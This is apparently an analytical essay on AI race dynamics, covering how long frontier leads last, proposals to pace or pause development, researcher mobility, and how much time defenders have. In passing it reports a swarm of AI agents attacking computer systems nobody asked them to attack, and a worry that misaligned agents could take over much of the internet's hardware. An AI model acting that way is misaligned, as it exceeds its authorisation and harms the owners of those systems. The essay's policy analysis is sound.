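The claim that safety work needs more time has decent support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, partly because a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This view is a judgement rather than a measurement, and slowing down also has drawbacks. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls the idea of "pacing" vague and warns that delay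 would postpone the benefits of AI.

Almost every lead on record is shorter than the year or two this plan needs. GPT-4's lead of about a year would barely have been enough, and the American lead over China has averaged seven months. A few months could still help a great deal if a developer used them at the right time. Gan's model assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, but a developer might not know when those three months had begun.

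In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races for a lead makes its rivals more likely to race too, so racing may not even serve its own interests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes nearly the opposite view. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), he said that the United States and China could set up a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead.

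Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, offer a way to reconcile these views. They model a deal in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for leading is large, the deal works only for some sizes of gap. A lead can therefore help a country bargain even if efforts to extend it do harm. A rival could weaken the leader's position by hiring its researchers, since the rival would then have less reason to bargain for the discoveries they know about.

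### The argument that leads are too short to pay for

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that dropping safety rules to win the AI race would make sense for a country only if the extra speed produced a lasting lead, the rules slowed developers down appreciably, and being first made the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

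There is good evidence that leads are short, but Abiri overstates how quickly they are shrinking. The article cites a fall in the American lead from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. Such percentages are a poor measure of how long a lead is, and this one has since risen again. Measured in months, the American lead has stayed within a fairly steady range since 2023. A country that is still seven months ahead after three years has a lasting lead, although it has to keep working to maintain it.

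Abiri also cites researcher mobility as a reason leads disappear, noting that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had a first degree from China and that turnover is high. Neither fact shows that knowledge reached a rival country, and most of the Chinese researchers who went to the United States stayed there.

Whether safety rules slow developers down depends on the rule. Much of the research Abiri cites on this is about environmental regulation, where good rules sometimes encouraged companies to innovate. A requirement to publish test results might delay an AI company by a few days, far less than a required three-month pause in training would.

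The main disagreement is about how much a short lead matters. Abiri concedes that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. Aschenbrenner expects a short lead to bring benefits of this kind, because AI that does AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. No lead has yet produced such an advantage, but no developer has fully automated its research.

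The two arguments are less opposed than they look. If leads last only months, they are a poor reason to drop safeguards, and they also give the leader too little time to make AI safe by slowing down alone.

### What leaders have done with their leads

OpenAI's lead after it released GPT-4 was the longest in recent years. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, two months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended the lead.

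As competition increased, OpenAI also spent less time on testing. It had tested GPT-4 for about six months before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days to run their tests. That month OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. This fits the prediction that leaders cut corners when rivals are close, though faster, more automated tests may explain some of the drop in testing time.

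Anthropic behaved more cautiously with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, keeping models of that strength from the public for more than three months. But a company can delay a release without slowing development, because it can use the unreleased model to build the next one. Its hidden lead may therefore grow while it appears to be waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to slow down together.

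Amodei's September essay is the clearest recent test of whether a leader will slow down alone, because he headed a company that many people thought was winning. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever other companies did. But he wanted to limit the speed of progress through coordination with other developers, and then with other countries. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training. So even a leader that wanted to slow down was unwilling to promise to do much of it alone.

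The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon supported the idea, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting it into practice would be harder. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and should not be trusted to set its own pace. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord does not limit speed, so each company still gains as much by going faster.

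### A three-month pause

Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and seven months ahead of its nearest foreign one. If it stops improving its models for three months to work on safety, and everyone else keeps going at the usual speed, it will end up one month behind the domestic rival and four months ahead of the foreign one.

| Who pauses | Leader against domestic rival | Leader against foreign rival | Country's lead |
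|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 7 months |
| The leader alone, for three months | 1 month behind | 4 months ahead | 5 months |
| Both domestic companies, for three months | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 4 months |
| The leader for three months, its domestic rival for the last one | level | 4 months ahead | 4 months |

The leader's gap over its domestic rival limits how long it can pause and stay ahead. It could pause for three months and still be well ahead of the foreign company, but its domestic rival would overtake it after two. Pausing alone would also delay the frontier by only two months, after which the most capable model would belong to a company that hadn't paused for safety work.

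Coordination at home removes this problem and leaves the country with a four-month lead instead of five. The arrangement in the last row may be easier to agree on, because the rival has to stop for only one month. It resembles the equilibrium in which a leader waits for its rival to catch up, but the leader has to give up its whole advantage.

A pause might shorten the leader's lead by less than the table suggests. If the leader's compute keeps growing while it pauses, it loses only three months of progress in methods. At the growth rates used in the lag formula, that reduces its lead by about 1.2 months once it has trained its next model. Rivals may also slow down when they have less to copy. But estimates of the lead between American companies can be wrong by months, so a developer that thinks it is two months ahead may not be ahead at all.

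A freeze on job moves would be a much less reliable way to make the lead long enough for the pause. If ideas spread quickly through papers and other routes, the freeze would add about 0.8 months, raising the lead from two months to 2.8, which is still too short. If ideas spread slowly through those routes, it would add 6.5 months and leave plenty of time.

A formal agreement between companies to slow down may break competition law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an antitrust exemption for AI companies, calling the request a ruse, and propose another way to organise safety talks. A government could also impose the pause itself, without an agreement between the companies.

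### What job moves change

The best-supported effect of mobility on racing is that it adds competitors. People who left leading laboratories founded Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually means more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may determine the outcome. The evidence that ordinary hiring narrows gaps between existing competitors is weaker, and the models give conflicting results on whether narrower gaps make developers less careful.

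Mobility might also give companies less reason to rush, because rivals will soon learn whatever they discover. In Gan's model, companies that all publish their findings immediately slow down to the pace a common rule would set, since nobody can get ahead. Job moves spread findings more slowly and only partially, so applying the result to them is conjecture. Developers have continued to race even though leads are already short. They may be competing for customers and investors, whom a company can keep after losing its technical lead.

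Researchers who change employers can bring safety methods with them as well as ways to make models more capable. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at DeepMind after leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's disbanded safety team, joined Anthropic in 2024 to continue similar work. These cases show that expertise moved, but not that it made the new employers' models safer. Companies have less reason to keep safety methods secret than capability methods, because a disaster at a rival could hurt them too. If they publish their safety methods, rivals gain less by hiring their researchers.

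Spreading safety methods could even increase the risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, two states with low enmity toward each other both avoid the most powerful technology while one is behind, provided that using it carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If better safety methods cut that risk to just under 17 percent, both states use the technology at every stage, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce the total risk. This result is theoretical, and AI companies may not be in that range.

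Finally, researchers who can easily find another job are freer to leave over safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) starts its history of that month's safety debate with his resignation. Amodei's essay appeared within a week, but it gives other reasons for wanting to slow down. There is evidence that people leave over safety and attract attention, but hardly any that their leaving changes a company's pace. Such departures could also do harm if the staff who stay are the least worried about safety.

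### Time for defenders

A short lag also matters to people who don't build frontier models, such as a hospital's security team. Once a leading company shows that its AI can find and exploit software flaws, the lag is how long defenders have to fix their systems before others have AI that can do the same.

Defenders have to plan for two dates. The first is when a second company sells a similar model, which happened about two weeks after Mythos Preview. Such a model may refuse harmful requests, and the company can cut off customers who misuse it. The second date is when someone releases an equally strong open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. UK AISI's cyber tests suggest a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, while scaling01's forecast for Chinese models was 11 months.

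If an organisation needs six months to replace its vulnerable software, a four-month lag would leave it exposed for two months, while an 11-month lag would let it finish five months early. Amodei worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over much of the internet's hardware by some time between March and September 2027. If open models followed four to seven months later, anyone could have that capability between July 2027 and April 2028.

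A pause at the frontier would delay the next advance but not the spread of capabilities that leaders have already demonstrated, because followers would keep working towards those. Once a capability exists, defenders gain more from early access to the model than from a pause. Selected organisations, for example, got Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Claude Fable 5. A researcher who took the method behind such a capability to a developer of open models would shorten that head start.
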